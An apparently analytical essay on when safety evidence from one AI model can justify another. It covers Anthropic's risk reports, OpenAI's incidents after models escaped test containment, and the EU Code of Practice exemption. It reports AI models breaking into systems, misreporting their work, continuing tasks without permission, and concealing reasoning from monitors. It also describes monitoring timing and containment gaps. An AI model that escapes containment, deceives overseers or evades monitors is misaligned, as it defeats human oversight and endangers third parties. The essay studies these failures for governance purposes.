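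Anthropic ran only its automated tests of behaviour on two variants of its models. One was a version of Opus 4.6 that it had trained to refuse less often, for use in dangerous tests. The other was Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with fewer refusals for classified government work. Both differed only slightly from models that had received full alignment assessments, so the company assumed that their capabilities and behaviour during training would be about the same.

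These checks found changes that went beyond the purpose of the fine-tuning. Claude Gov cooperated more with misuse, including some kinds that Anthropic hadn't meant to permit. The variant of Opus 4.6 scored modestly higher for deception and self-preservation, though within the range of recent models, and was much more lenient when grading other models' harmful answers. Anthropic found some mild causes for concern in this variant but little sign of severe or hidden misalignment, and it saw no specific reason to worry about sabotage by Claude Gov. Because of technical limits, Anthropic tested Claude Gov with a simpler set-up and compared it with a different group of models, so a small difference from the original Sonnet 4.5 would have been harder to interpret.

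Both variants also mentioned less often that they might be in a test. Anthropic attributed this to the variants refusing less, rather than recognising fewer tests, because it thought the original models tended to bring up testing when they refused a request. A lab that counted such remarks to correct its misconduct rates, without knowing about this link to refusals, would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

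METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a different part of the report, which rated the risk from automated research by Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model as "very low". It concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. Some of the tests behind the rating had become too easy. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one of Anthropic's two internal sets of research problems. A successor could be much better at research and get the same score, so a light check that used those problems would not detect the improvement.

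### The August 2026 report

In April, Anthropic published a separate report on Claude Mythos Preview instead of waiting to cover such a capable model in the next Risk Report. Anthropic wrote that it appeared to be the best-aligned model the company had released, but that it sometimes took concerning actions. The report included a section on extending its findings to future models.

Anthropic's next periodic report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), covers the company's models as of 15 July. Its misalignment analysis focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The report covers all other models in about one page, and an internal model that closely resembled the Mythos models would be among them. Model 2 received more attention because it was stronger. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's description of it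 as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

How much stronger Model 2 was depends on which earlier model it is compared with. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Model 2 was therefore 12.5 points above Mythos 5 but only 8 points above Mythos Preview, the older of the two. Using Mythos 5 as the reference because it was newer, and so presumably more capable, would have exaggerated the advance on this test.

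Anthropic again argued partly from experience, claiming that the record of its earlier models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. It supported this claim with research on deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it had trained the new models, and an alignment assessment. The argument from experience takes up about a page and the assessment about six. Anthropic listed as one limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with smaller models a poor guide.

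In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". According to the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

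Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these incidents. In three of them, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. In another, AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a mistake in the set-up can't explain why the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

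The incidents weakened the argument from experience, which relies on earlier models having given no significant warning signs. A lab that uses earlier models' good records as evidence about new models must also take bad results into account, as Anthropic did. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the "low" rating and refers to the August report to explain it. Anthropic measured hacking skills again for the new models and found them the strongest of any it had released. Those skills would make a repeat of the incidents more dangerous even if the new models were no more inclined to misbehave than earlier ones.

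The August report also revealed a fault in an earlier safeguard. Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", counting these classifiers among its main protections. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the gap may have added little risk. But Anthropic could have tested the classifiers on every new model during those eleven months without noticing that some conversations never passed through them.

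thezvi had been sceptical of periodic reports but changed his mind after reading this one, because Anthropic had disclosed mistakes that it could have kept quiet. His approval assumed that it hadn't left out anything worse. He did object to the coverage date, a month before publication, which he thought was a long time at the current pace. Claude Opus 5, for example, came out too late for the report to have to cover it. Anthropic had given its reason when it introduced coverage dates in July. It wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months, which was hard if staff had to include last-minute changes. With a coverage date 30 days old and six months until the next report, readers could be relying on a description of Anthropic's models that was seven months out of date. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months,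 it would more than triple in that time.

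## OpenAI's training runs after the July 2026 incident

OpenAI stopped training for a time because of its July 2026 incident, whereas Anthropic responded to its own incidents by raising a risk rating. In the OpenAI incident, models escaped from a hacking test, broke into Hugging Face and took the test's answers from the company's production database. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most advanced public model that summer, and a stronger unreleased one, according to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). Over the next four months, OpenAI repeatedly had to decide how much it could infer from one training run about the next.

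### What carried over from the break-in

The break-in showed that OpenAI's containment had failed against models with Sol's hacking skill. That finding is easy to apply to more skilled models, which could probably escape too. Astra, OpenAI's next model, took no part in the break-in but was significantly more capable than Sol, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI put Astra under its strictest controls without waiting for it to escape.

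OpenAI's record before July is much weaker evidence. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story published by DT Next, describes how two employees told executives months before the incident that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. If the employees were right, OpenAI could have missed an earlier, quieter escape. A company spokesman told the newspaper that OpenAI took security concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster".

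Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, blamed both poor security and "sloppy model training practices" that gave the models a tendency to behave this way. If he is right about the training, OpenAI should expect the same tendency in every model it trains the same way. Better containment would make the tendency less dangerous but would not remove it.

### Small runs before a large one

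After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It later restored a more limited way to run code, and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring.

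The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first to see how its models behaved, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence that the models were aligned. The company announced this on 18 August and restarted the large run ten days later, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

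Small runs are a reasonable way to test safeguards. Engineers can see whether a monitor raises an alarm when a model probes the network, count the false alarms, practise stopping a run, and check whether a change to the scoring has reduced cheating. Small runs are less useful for predicting what the model will be like at the end of a large run. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, so the finished model will be more skilled than any the small runs produced and may have found ways to cheat that take longer to learn.

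Small runs can miss rare failures even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the large run consists of 10 million practice tasks, the small runs add up to 500,000, and the model crosses a security boundary an average of once per million tasks. The chance of seeing this at least once in the small runs is only about 39%, while the large run would produce about ten cases. If there are none in the small runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about six in a million, which would produce about 60 cases in the large run.

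With monitoring throughout the large run, OpenAI needed the small runs to justify only the first part of it. If that part passed without trouble, it could help to justify the next. This is close to the staged approach that Bishop and colleagues analysed for self-driving vehicles. It works if trouble begins with minor misconduct that the monitors notice, and if staff can stop the run before anything worse happens.

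Outsiders can't easily judge whether the small runs were enough. The accounts of the August announcement by Help Net Security and The Tribune don't give the number or size of the small runs, their results, or the results OpenAI would have needed to see. A drug company with a comparability protocol has to set the tests and limits before it makes the new batches. Without something similar, outsiders can't tell whether the small runs met a standard OpenAI had set beforehand or whether its staff only decided the results were reassuring after seeing them.

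### Monitoring by capability class

OpenAI published a rule requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

According to Help Net Security, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. These check the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert was for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was false, and were expected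 to pause the activity if they couldn't.

A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is a long time for a skilled hacker. OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research workload from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Those 35 seconds don't include the time before somebody decides to stop the work. The Control Room is part of the system that runs the models, so research projects don't each have to build their own off switch.

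Assigning safeguards by capability reuses what OpenAI learned from Sol about what a model at that level can do. OpenAI can apply safeguards to every later model at or above that level without first proving that each one is dangerous. If it monitors a harmless model by mistake, it wastes some computing power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, has a similar structure. When a model reaches "High" capability, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. At "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

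The class also has to be right, and capability tests can miss some of a model's skills. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties, treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do. It adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, when its tests had neither confirmed nor ruled out the Critical level. On 1 September it announced that Astra did need extra layers of safety in development and after release.

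A model's class determines which safeguards the lab switches on, but those safeguards may not work on every model in the class. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* summarises an Axios report that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning, or of writing misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. The sources are anonymous, and the summary doesn't identify which company's models these were. A monitor that worked well on Sol could fail on a successor that behaves this way, even though both are in the class that requires it. OpenAI says it measures how reliably monitors can detect problems in a model, during training and before deployment. It would have to repeat that measurement for each new model.

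The rule also leaves out models that are weaker than Sol but more likely to misbehave. Such models could do less damage, so exempting them may be a sensible way to save money. In August, OpenAI planned to update the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together and to take more account of the environments models operate in. No revised version seems to have appeared by late November.

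### The second escape

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run, a research model in training used a gap in the company's network restrictions to gain limited access to the internet and send a question to a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It isn't clear whether the model came from the restarted run.

The harm seems to have been slight, but the escape showed that the August work on containment had missed something. The fault was in how OpenAI had configured its network, so it may have been there during earlier tests that found nothing wrong. When a model doesn't escape during a test, the network may still have a gap that the model didn't find in the time it had.

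By November, OpenAI had decided that frontier training should have no live internet access, given the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It now uses sandboxes to limit what the model may do, virtual machines to separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and further barriers to cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of models attack these barriers and also try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

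### The guidelines of 28 September

Eight days after the second escape, OpenAI published guidelines for approving training runs. It wants "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally strong enough to count as a safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical parts of the guidelines, and thezvi outlines the rest. Put in order, they ask the developer to do the following:

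1. *Write the safety document*, setting out the risks of the run and the evidence that the safeguards are adequate.
2. *Check the training.* People and AI agents review the training data. Staff also study earlier runs and adjust the scoring so that a model loses marks for exploiting a flaw in a task. Automated graders must not see the model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to disguise it.
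3. *Measure the model's alignment*, including under worst-case conditions. Staff track how often the model recognises a test, and set a level that blocks the run.
4. *Attack the containment* with checkpoints from frontier training runs, after analysing whether the exercise itself is safe. Staff also attack every service that the model could reach during training.
5. *Monitor the run live.* A serious alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the run. Staff keep the records in storage that nobody can edit later.
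6. *Write a dissent*, also called a pre-mortem, which explains how the run could go wrong.
7. *Get approval* from the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist.
8. *Be ready to stop*, by keeping the ability to pause the run and return to an earlier state. After an incident, staff look for the cause and disclose what they found.

If all three approvals are necessary, each approver has a veto. A new finding that undermined the safety document would be an obvious reason to pause under the last step. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the approvers, so that the decision isn't concentrated at one level of management. The three approvers all work for the company that wants the run finished, whereas Southern Nuclear had to persuade a regulator that could examine its records and refuse.

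It is less clear whether one run's case could be reused for the next. Every frontier run needs a document, so an old approval can't simply cover a new run. But under the guidelines, staff are supposed to learn from earlier runs, and there doesn't seem to be a limit on how much of an old document they may copy. The sections on uneditable records and the on-call rota would carry over well, because these work the same way whichever model is in training. A review of training data applies only to that data. The containment tests need repeating with each stronger checkpoint, which the guidelines appear to provide for. A lab should be least willing to copy the alignment results.

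OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If each new level does bring such complexity, a safety case written for one level might cover another run at that level, but it could hardly cover a run meant to go beyond it.

The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to a rule for reuse. Under it, OpenAI records why a model's risks are acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". OpenAI could then reuse the justification for later runs until one of those conditions occurred. Anthropic's February report published a list of such conditions, several of them numerical, while OpenAI's framework has the company write them case by case. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models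 it uses internally. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not deployment, so a good argument for a training run wouldn't justify releasing the resulting model.

thezvi has another objection, which matters particularly for reuse. He thinks OpenAI should record a misalignment incident whenever a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a barrier stops it or the model gives up. Suppose two runs both finish without an escape. In one the model never tried, and in the other it tried 40 times and the barriers held. If OpenAI counts only successful escapes, the two runs have the same record. But the second gives a strong warning about the next model, which will probably be a better hacker and may have the same inclination.

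He also worries about relying on a list of specific steps, though he considers this one much better than existing practice. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, rather than describing them only as a goal.

### Astra and Sol on the same test

AISI ran the same test on two successive OpenAI models to see whether they would go beyond their instructions. The test was fully simulated, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). A lab that had reused Sol's result for Astra would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about 4.6.

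The difference is probably not due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 14 of 48 runs and 3 of 48 runs. If those were the counts, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.006, compared with 0.37 for the two Mythos checkpoints.

AISI's percentages don't show what changed between the models, because completing an attack takes both the inclination to try and the skill to succeed. If both models tried in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in only about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in almost all of them, they would produce roughly these figures without any difference in inclination. Or Astra may have been more willing to exceed its instructions. A count of failed attempts would help separate these explanations, which is another reason to record them.

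A model that completes more attacks is more dangerous whether its skill or its inclination has changed, so the distinction hardly matters for OpenAI's containment. It matters more for deciding what to reuse. If only skill had changed, OpenAI might still be able to use Sol's conduct results to judge Astra's intentions, and could concentrate on stronger barriers. If inclination had changed as well, those results would be out of date too. Both models may also have realised that they were in a simulation and behaved differently than they would on a real network.

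### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and decided the same month not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, continued tasks without permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The decision was separate from the pause in training after the second escape, because GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models concerned.

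The new model arrived within a month of the old one, and a lab could easily have used that as a reason to skip tests. A limit on effective compute like the one in Anthropic's old policy might not have required a new assessment. OpenAI found the regression because it tested the new model's behavior and compared it with the old model's. We don't know how extensive those tests were, so they may have been closer to a light check than a full assessment. If so, the result would suggest that light checks can find faults, at least those a lab already knows to look for.

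OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had done much worse than Sol in AISI's simulation, but later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This may be partly because the available protections work better against some faults than others. AISI had switched off filters that could stop some attacks in public use. A filter outside the model can block a dangerous request, but it's less able to correct a model that gives a false account of its own work, because that requires checking what the model really did.

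Comparing a new model with the previous one can show that the new model is worse, but if the previous model wasn't safe enough, a successor that matches it will still pass. OpenAI would need a fixed limit on dishonesty or unauthorised action that applies to every model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the decision as fairly routine because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, which made the decision easier. A harder test of the approval process would be a model that customers liked better than the old one but that was more dangerous to everyone else.

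OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning runs and later members of the GPT-6 family. It is therefore assuming that the fault came mainly from the training that followed the base model, or that more training can correct it. Restarting from the base model is safer than training the shelved model until it passes the honesty tests, but OpenAI would still need new tests to judge the result.

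### A review at each stage

In its 18 November post, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model can move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
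| Research | Isolated environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Practical work for employees, who can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, company code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Work for the public and other organisations, including on users' own computers | Alignment and system-level controls |

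The reviews are necessary because the same model faces new conditions at each stage. During training, OpenAI can't observe how the model would behave with the live internet, company messages or a customer's files. OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment when it gives the model access that the earlier stage didn't test. Employees who use the model first can supply some of the missing evidence, but they behave differently from the public and are much less likely to attack its safeguards.

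This arrangement reduces OpenAI's need to rely on results from older models, because each model builds up its own record as it gains access. But OpenAI still needs those results when a model first gets internet access, because it knows only how that model behaved without access and how earlier models behaved with it. OpenAI can use deployment simulation to reduce this uncertainty, though the method is weakest for tasks that older models never did.

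Outsiders are beginning to examine parts of this process. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes these agreements. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It will have access to the run's checkpoints, training records and monitoring records. By comparing early checkpoints with late ones, METR could learn how well a model's behaviour after brief training predicts its behaviour after long training, which OpenAI needed to know in August.

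Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three depend partly on the last. If models can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, a record with no known attempts is much weaker evidence. Transluce, another research organisation, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests and see some of OpenAI's safety case documents. Goodfire will study the internal activity of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

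None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, such as getting the approvals in the September guidelines. thezvi considers the work worthwhile but far short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain how redactions affect them, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR told reporters that in an earlier pilot with METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

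Outside assessors may also not know whether a model's design changed between two runs, which is the fact they most need to compare them. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of telling an outsider about the internal designs of its models. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. The three had warned colleagues about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Anthropic also withholds its designs from METR, under an agreement that otherwise gives METR's staff much the same access as employees. A new design could make old monitoring results invalid while every test score stayed on trend, and an assessor who didn't know about the change would have no reason to ask for the monitoring tests to be repeated.

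## The European Union's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

OpenAI's guidelines leave its staff to judge how much of one run's safety document they can reuse for the next, but the European Union has a written test. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lets companies that sign it skip some checks on a new model if they show that it is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one. Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter sets out the conditions.

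The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code is obeying the Act. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, about the scale of GPT-4.

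Before releasing such a model, a company normally has to identify its risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable and add safeguards if they aren't. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. Independent evaluators test the model too. The company then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

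### The conditions

To use the exemption, a company needs a *safe reference model*. A model can serve as one for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter, or it has completed the full assessment. In the second case, the company must have found its risks acceptable and the AI Office must have its Model Report.
2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards, and about the tools and access it has.
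3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model is similarly safe or safer for that risk if it meets three more:

1. After looking for possible risks, the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, within a "negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
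3. The company knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

The reference model can belong to another developer if the company has all the information needed to assess that model fully, including its parameters (the numbers set during training). A company that fine-tunes an openly published model might therefore be able to use the original as its reference, though the published parameters alone wouldn't be enough. *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face's comments on an earlier draft of the Code, welcomed the effort to avoid duplicate work on derived models.

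Each comparison is between one version of each model. Changing a model's tools or safeguards makes it a different version, so a company can't assume that an assessment of a model without a browser also covers the same model with one.

The benchmarks can be short, but they have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing. Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. The quick automated checks that companies run during training don't have to meet these standards, so a company can't rely on them alone for the exemption.

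A company must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and gaps in what it knows about the reference model. This is hard to combine with the allowance for a negligible error, which lets a new model score very slightly higher than the reference, because a wide margin might require it to score well below. The Code gives no figure for the margin or the negligible error. One sensible approach would be to require enough trials to show, as in an equivalence test, that any real increase is very small.

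If the reference model loses its status, for instance because the company discovers a danger in it, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the checks it skipped. A company that releases a new model every six weeks could release four more in that time. It may have to act sooner, though, because a company must update a Model Report if a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" materially undermines its argument that the risk is acceptable, and reference models count as similar under the Code. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the reference for a cheaper model, the Hugging Face break-in would have been a reason to review the cheaper model's report without waiting six months.

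### What a company can skip

The exemption mainly removes outside checks:

| Requirement | For an exempted model |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation | Not required |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Not required |
| Model Report update every six months, for a company's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified |
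| Published summary of the Model Report | Not required |
| Published summary of the company's safety framework | Not required if all the company's models qualify |
| The company's own risk assessment and tests | Still required |
| Model Report to the AI Office, including a justification of the exemption | Still required |
| Safeguards, security, monitoring and incident reports | Still required |

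Without the exemption, a company would have to let suitable evaluators use the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards after release, and read any written reasoning that these models produce.

The exemption from six-monthly updates will rarely matter for a weaker model, since the updates apply only to a company's most capable models. It could matter for a variant as capable as the reference model. The company would still have to update the report if a material change, such as further post-training or access to new tools, undermined its argument that the risk was acceptable.

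In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, illustrates the exemption by imagining a developer training Anthropic's three sizes of model, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at once. He says that if the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it will have "very few specific things to do" for them.

The text of the Code allows less than that. The developer would still have to identify the smaller models' risks, test them with state-of-the-art methods and decide whether the risks were acceptable. It could save some work by covering all three models in one Model Report if readers couldn't understand one model's assessment without the others. But most of the saving would come from not having to involve outside evaluators or publish the results.

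### A cheaper sibling and a stronger successor

Suppose a company has fully assessed a model called Large. It then builds Small, a cheaper model with similar training and the same safeguards, and Next, a stronger successor. The scores below are invented percentages, and higher scores mean more potential for harm.

| Light benchmark | Large (reference) | Small | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology laboratory questions answered correctly | 62 | 51 | 64 |
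| Hacking exercises completed | 48 | 35 | 63 |
| Long tasks completed without help | 40 | 29 | 47 |
| Simulated users persuaded of a false claim | 22 | 23 | 22 |

Small scores well below Large on the first three benchmarks but one point higher on persuasion. If each model had 400 conversations, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 5 points lower to 7 points higher. One point could easily be noise, but the company hasn't shown that the real difference is negligible. The company would need about 3,300 conversations with each model to narrow the interval to 2 points either side, which is feasible with simulated users.

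Some allowance for error is necessary because even an exact copy of Large would sometimes score higher by chance. With ten independent benchmarks and no possibility of ties, the copy would have a more than 99.9% chance of scoring higher than Large on at least one.

The company can't use the exemption for cyberattacks, because Next completes 63% of the hacking exercises and Large completes 48%. Next is also better at long tasks, which could help someone plan and carry out a biological attack. Even if the company disregarded the two-point gain in biology as minor, it would have to explain why the improvement at long tasks didn't materially increase the biological risk. It would have to do the same for manipulation, even though the persuasion scores are equal, because a model that can work alone for longer may be able to run a longer campaign.

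The test therefore suits cheaper versions of an existing model and excludes most successors, which developers usually release because they are more capable. Small capability gains are harder to classify. For example, METR measured a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about 18% longer than GPT-5's. OpenAI could have called that a minor gain, and the Code sets no percentage for deciding whether it was. Newer models can also score lower than older ones on some tests, as Claude Mythos 5 did against Mythos Preview on Anthropic's research test.

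A sibling with lower scores can still be more dangerous if it is cheap enough. Suppose Large succeeds in 5% of attempts at a cyberattack and costs $10 an attempt, while Small succeeds in 1% and costs $1. With $100, an attacker could make ten attempts with Large or a hundred with Small. If the attempts are independent and failed ones don't alert the target, the chance of at least one success is about 40% with Large and 63% with Small.

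A company that looked only at the benchmarks would miss this. But the Code lists the number of users a model has and how easily it can run at scale as possible sources of systemic risk, so a company should consider both when it looks for differences that might raise the risk.

### Whether light benchmarks can detect a change in conduct

The benchmark condition works best for capability tests, where a higher score means a model could do more damage. On a test of honesty or of refusing dangerous requests, a lower score is worse, so the condition, read literally, would let a less honest model pass because its score was lower. Signatories are asked to interpret the Code's rules in light of their purpose, so a company should count failures rather than successes on such tests.

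Even then, a light benchmark may have too few tasks to reveal a rise in rare misconduct. Some misconduct, such as the unrequested attack that Astra carried out in AISI's simulation, appears only in long tasks with tools. These tasks are usually too slow and expensive for a light benchmark.

The condition about known differences explicitly covers propensities, so GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have failed it for loss of control. OpenAI had found the model less honest than GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI hadn't tested for honesty, it wouldn't have known of any difference, and the model might have passed. The new formulation of Eprex might also have passed a condition like this, since Johnson & Johnson didn't know that the rubber stoppers would matter.

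The Code still requires a company to run state-of-the-art internal tests on an exempted model, including open-ended ones meant to find unexpected behaviour. These tests are more likely than the light benchmarks to reveal a change in behaviour, but no outsider has to repeat them.

### Models older than the Code

A model that was on the market before July 2025 can be a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. The experts who led the drafting name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time, in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act's rules began to apply in August 2025, but models already on the market had a two-year grace period, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*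 (2025). A new model could therefore rely on an older one that didn't yet have to comply.

This is less worrying than it sounds, because a new model no more capable than o3 would be far behind the leading models of late 2026, and long public use would probably have revealed o3's most obvious dangers.

But some older models posed risks themselves. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, notes that Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4 because the model might have reached a danger threshold for biological weapons. If a company used a model like that as its reference, the old model's risk might be acceptable only because of its safeguards, so the new model would need safeguards at least as good. Attackers may also have found ways past the old safeguards since 2025, which would give the company reason to doubt that the old model was still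 a safe reference.

The Code sets no date after which these older models stop qualifying. In their statement, the lead drafters asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, and such a review could lead to a cutoff date.

### Whether an exempted model can be a reference

Suppose Small qualifies for the exemption and the company later builds Small 2. The Code doesn't expressly state whether the company may compare Small 2 with Small or must compare it with Large.

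A reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, so Small probably can't be one. If Small can no longer rely on Large and has no other reference, Appendix 2 requires the company to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that Small hadn't completed all of it. The company could argue that Small did complete it, because the Code requires external evaluation "unless" a model is similarly safe or safer, and Small therefore met every requirement that applied to it. But excluding Small also fits the Code's purpose better, because it keeps every new model within one step of a model that went through the whole process or was on the market before the Code.

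The answer matters because small gains can add up, as they could under Anthropic's rules. If five models in a row each scored two points higher in biology than the one before, comparing the fifth with Large would require the company to explain a ten-point rise. If it could instead compare each model with the previous exempted one, it would never have to explain more than two points at a time, and no outside evaluator would have to test any of the five.

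Chains could also delay corrections. If Large lost its status, the company would have six months to deal with Small. If the deadline for Small 2 began only when Small lost its own status, Small 2 could go a year without the missing checks. But a serious fault in Large would often cast doubt on Small immediately, so the two deadlines might start together.

The AI Office could prevent these problems by stating that an exempted model can't be a reference.

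### The case for and against

The Code justifies reuse by proportionality, the principle that the work of assessing a model should match its risk. One of its recitals, which explain its aims, adds that companies "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". A company that releases three sizes of model, each needing external evaluation for four risks, would need twelve evaluations. Exempting the two smaller models leaves four. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so the exemption saves considerable time, especially when few people are qualified to do them.

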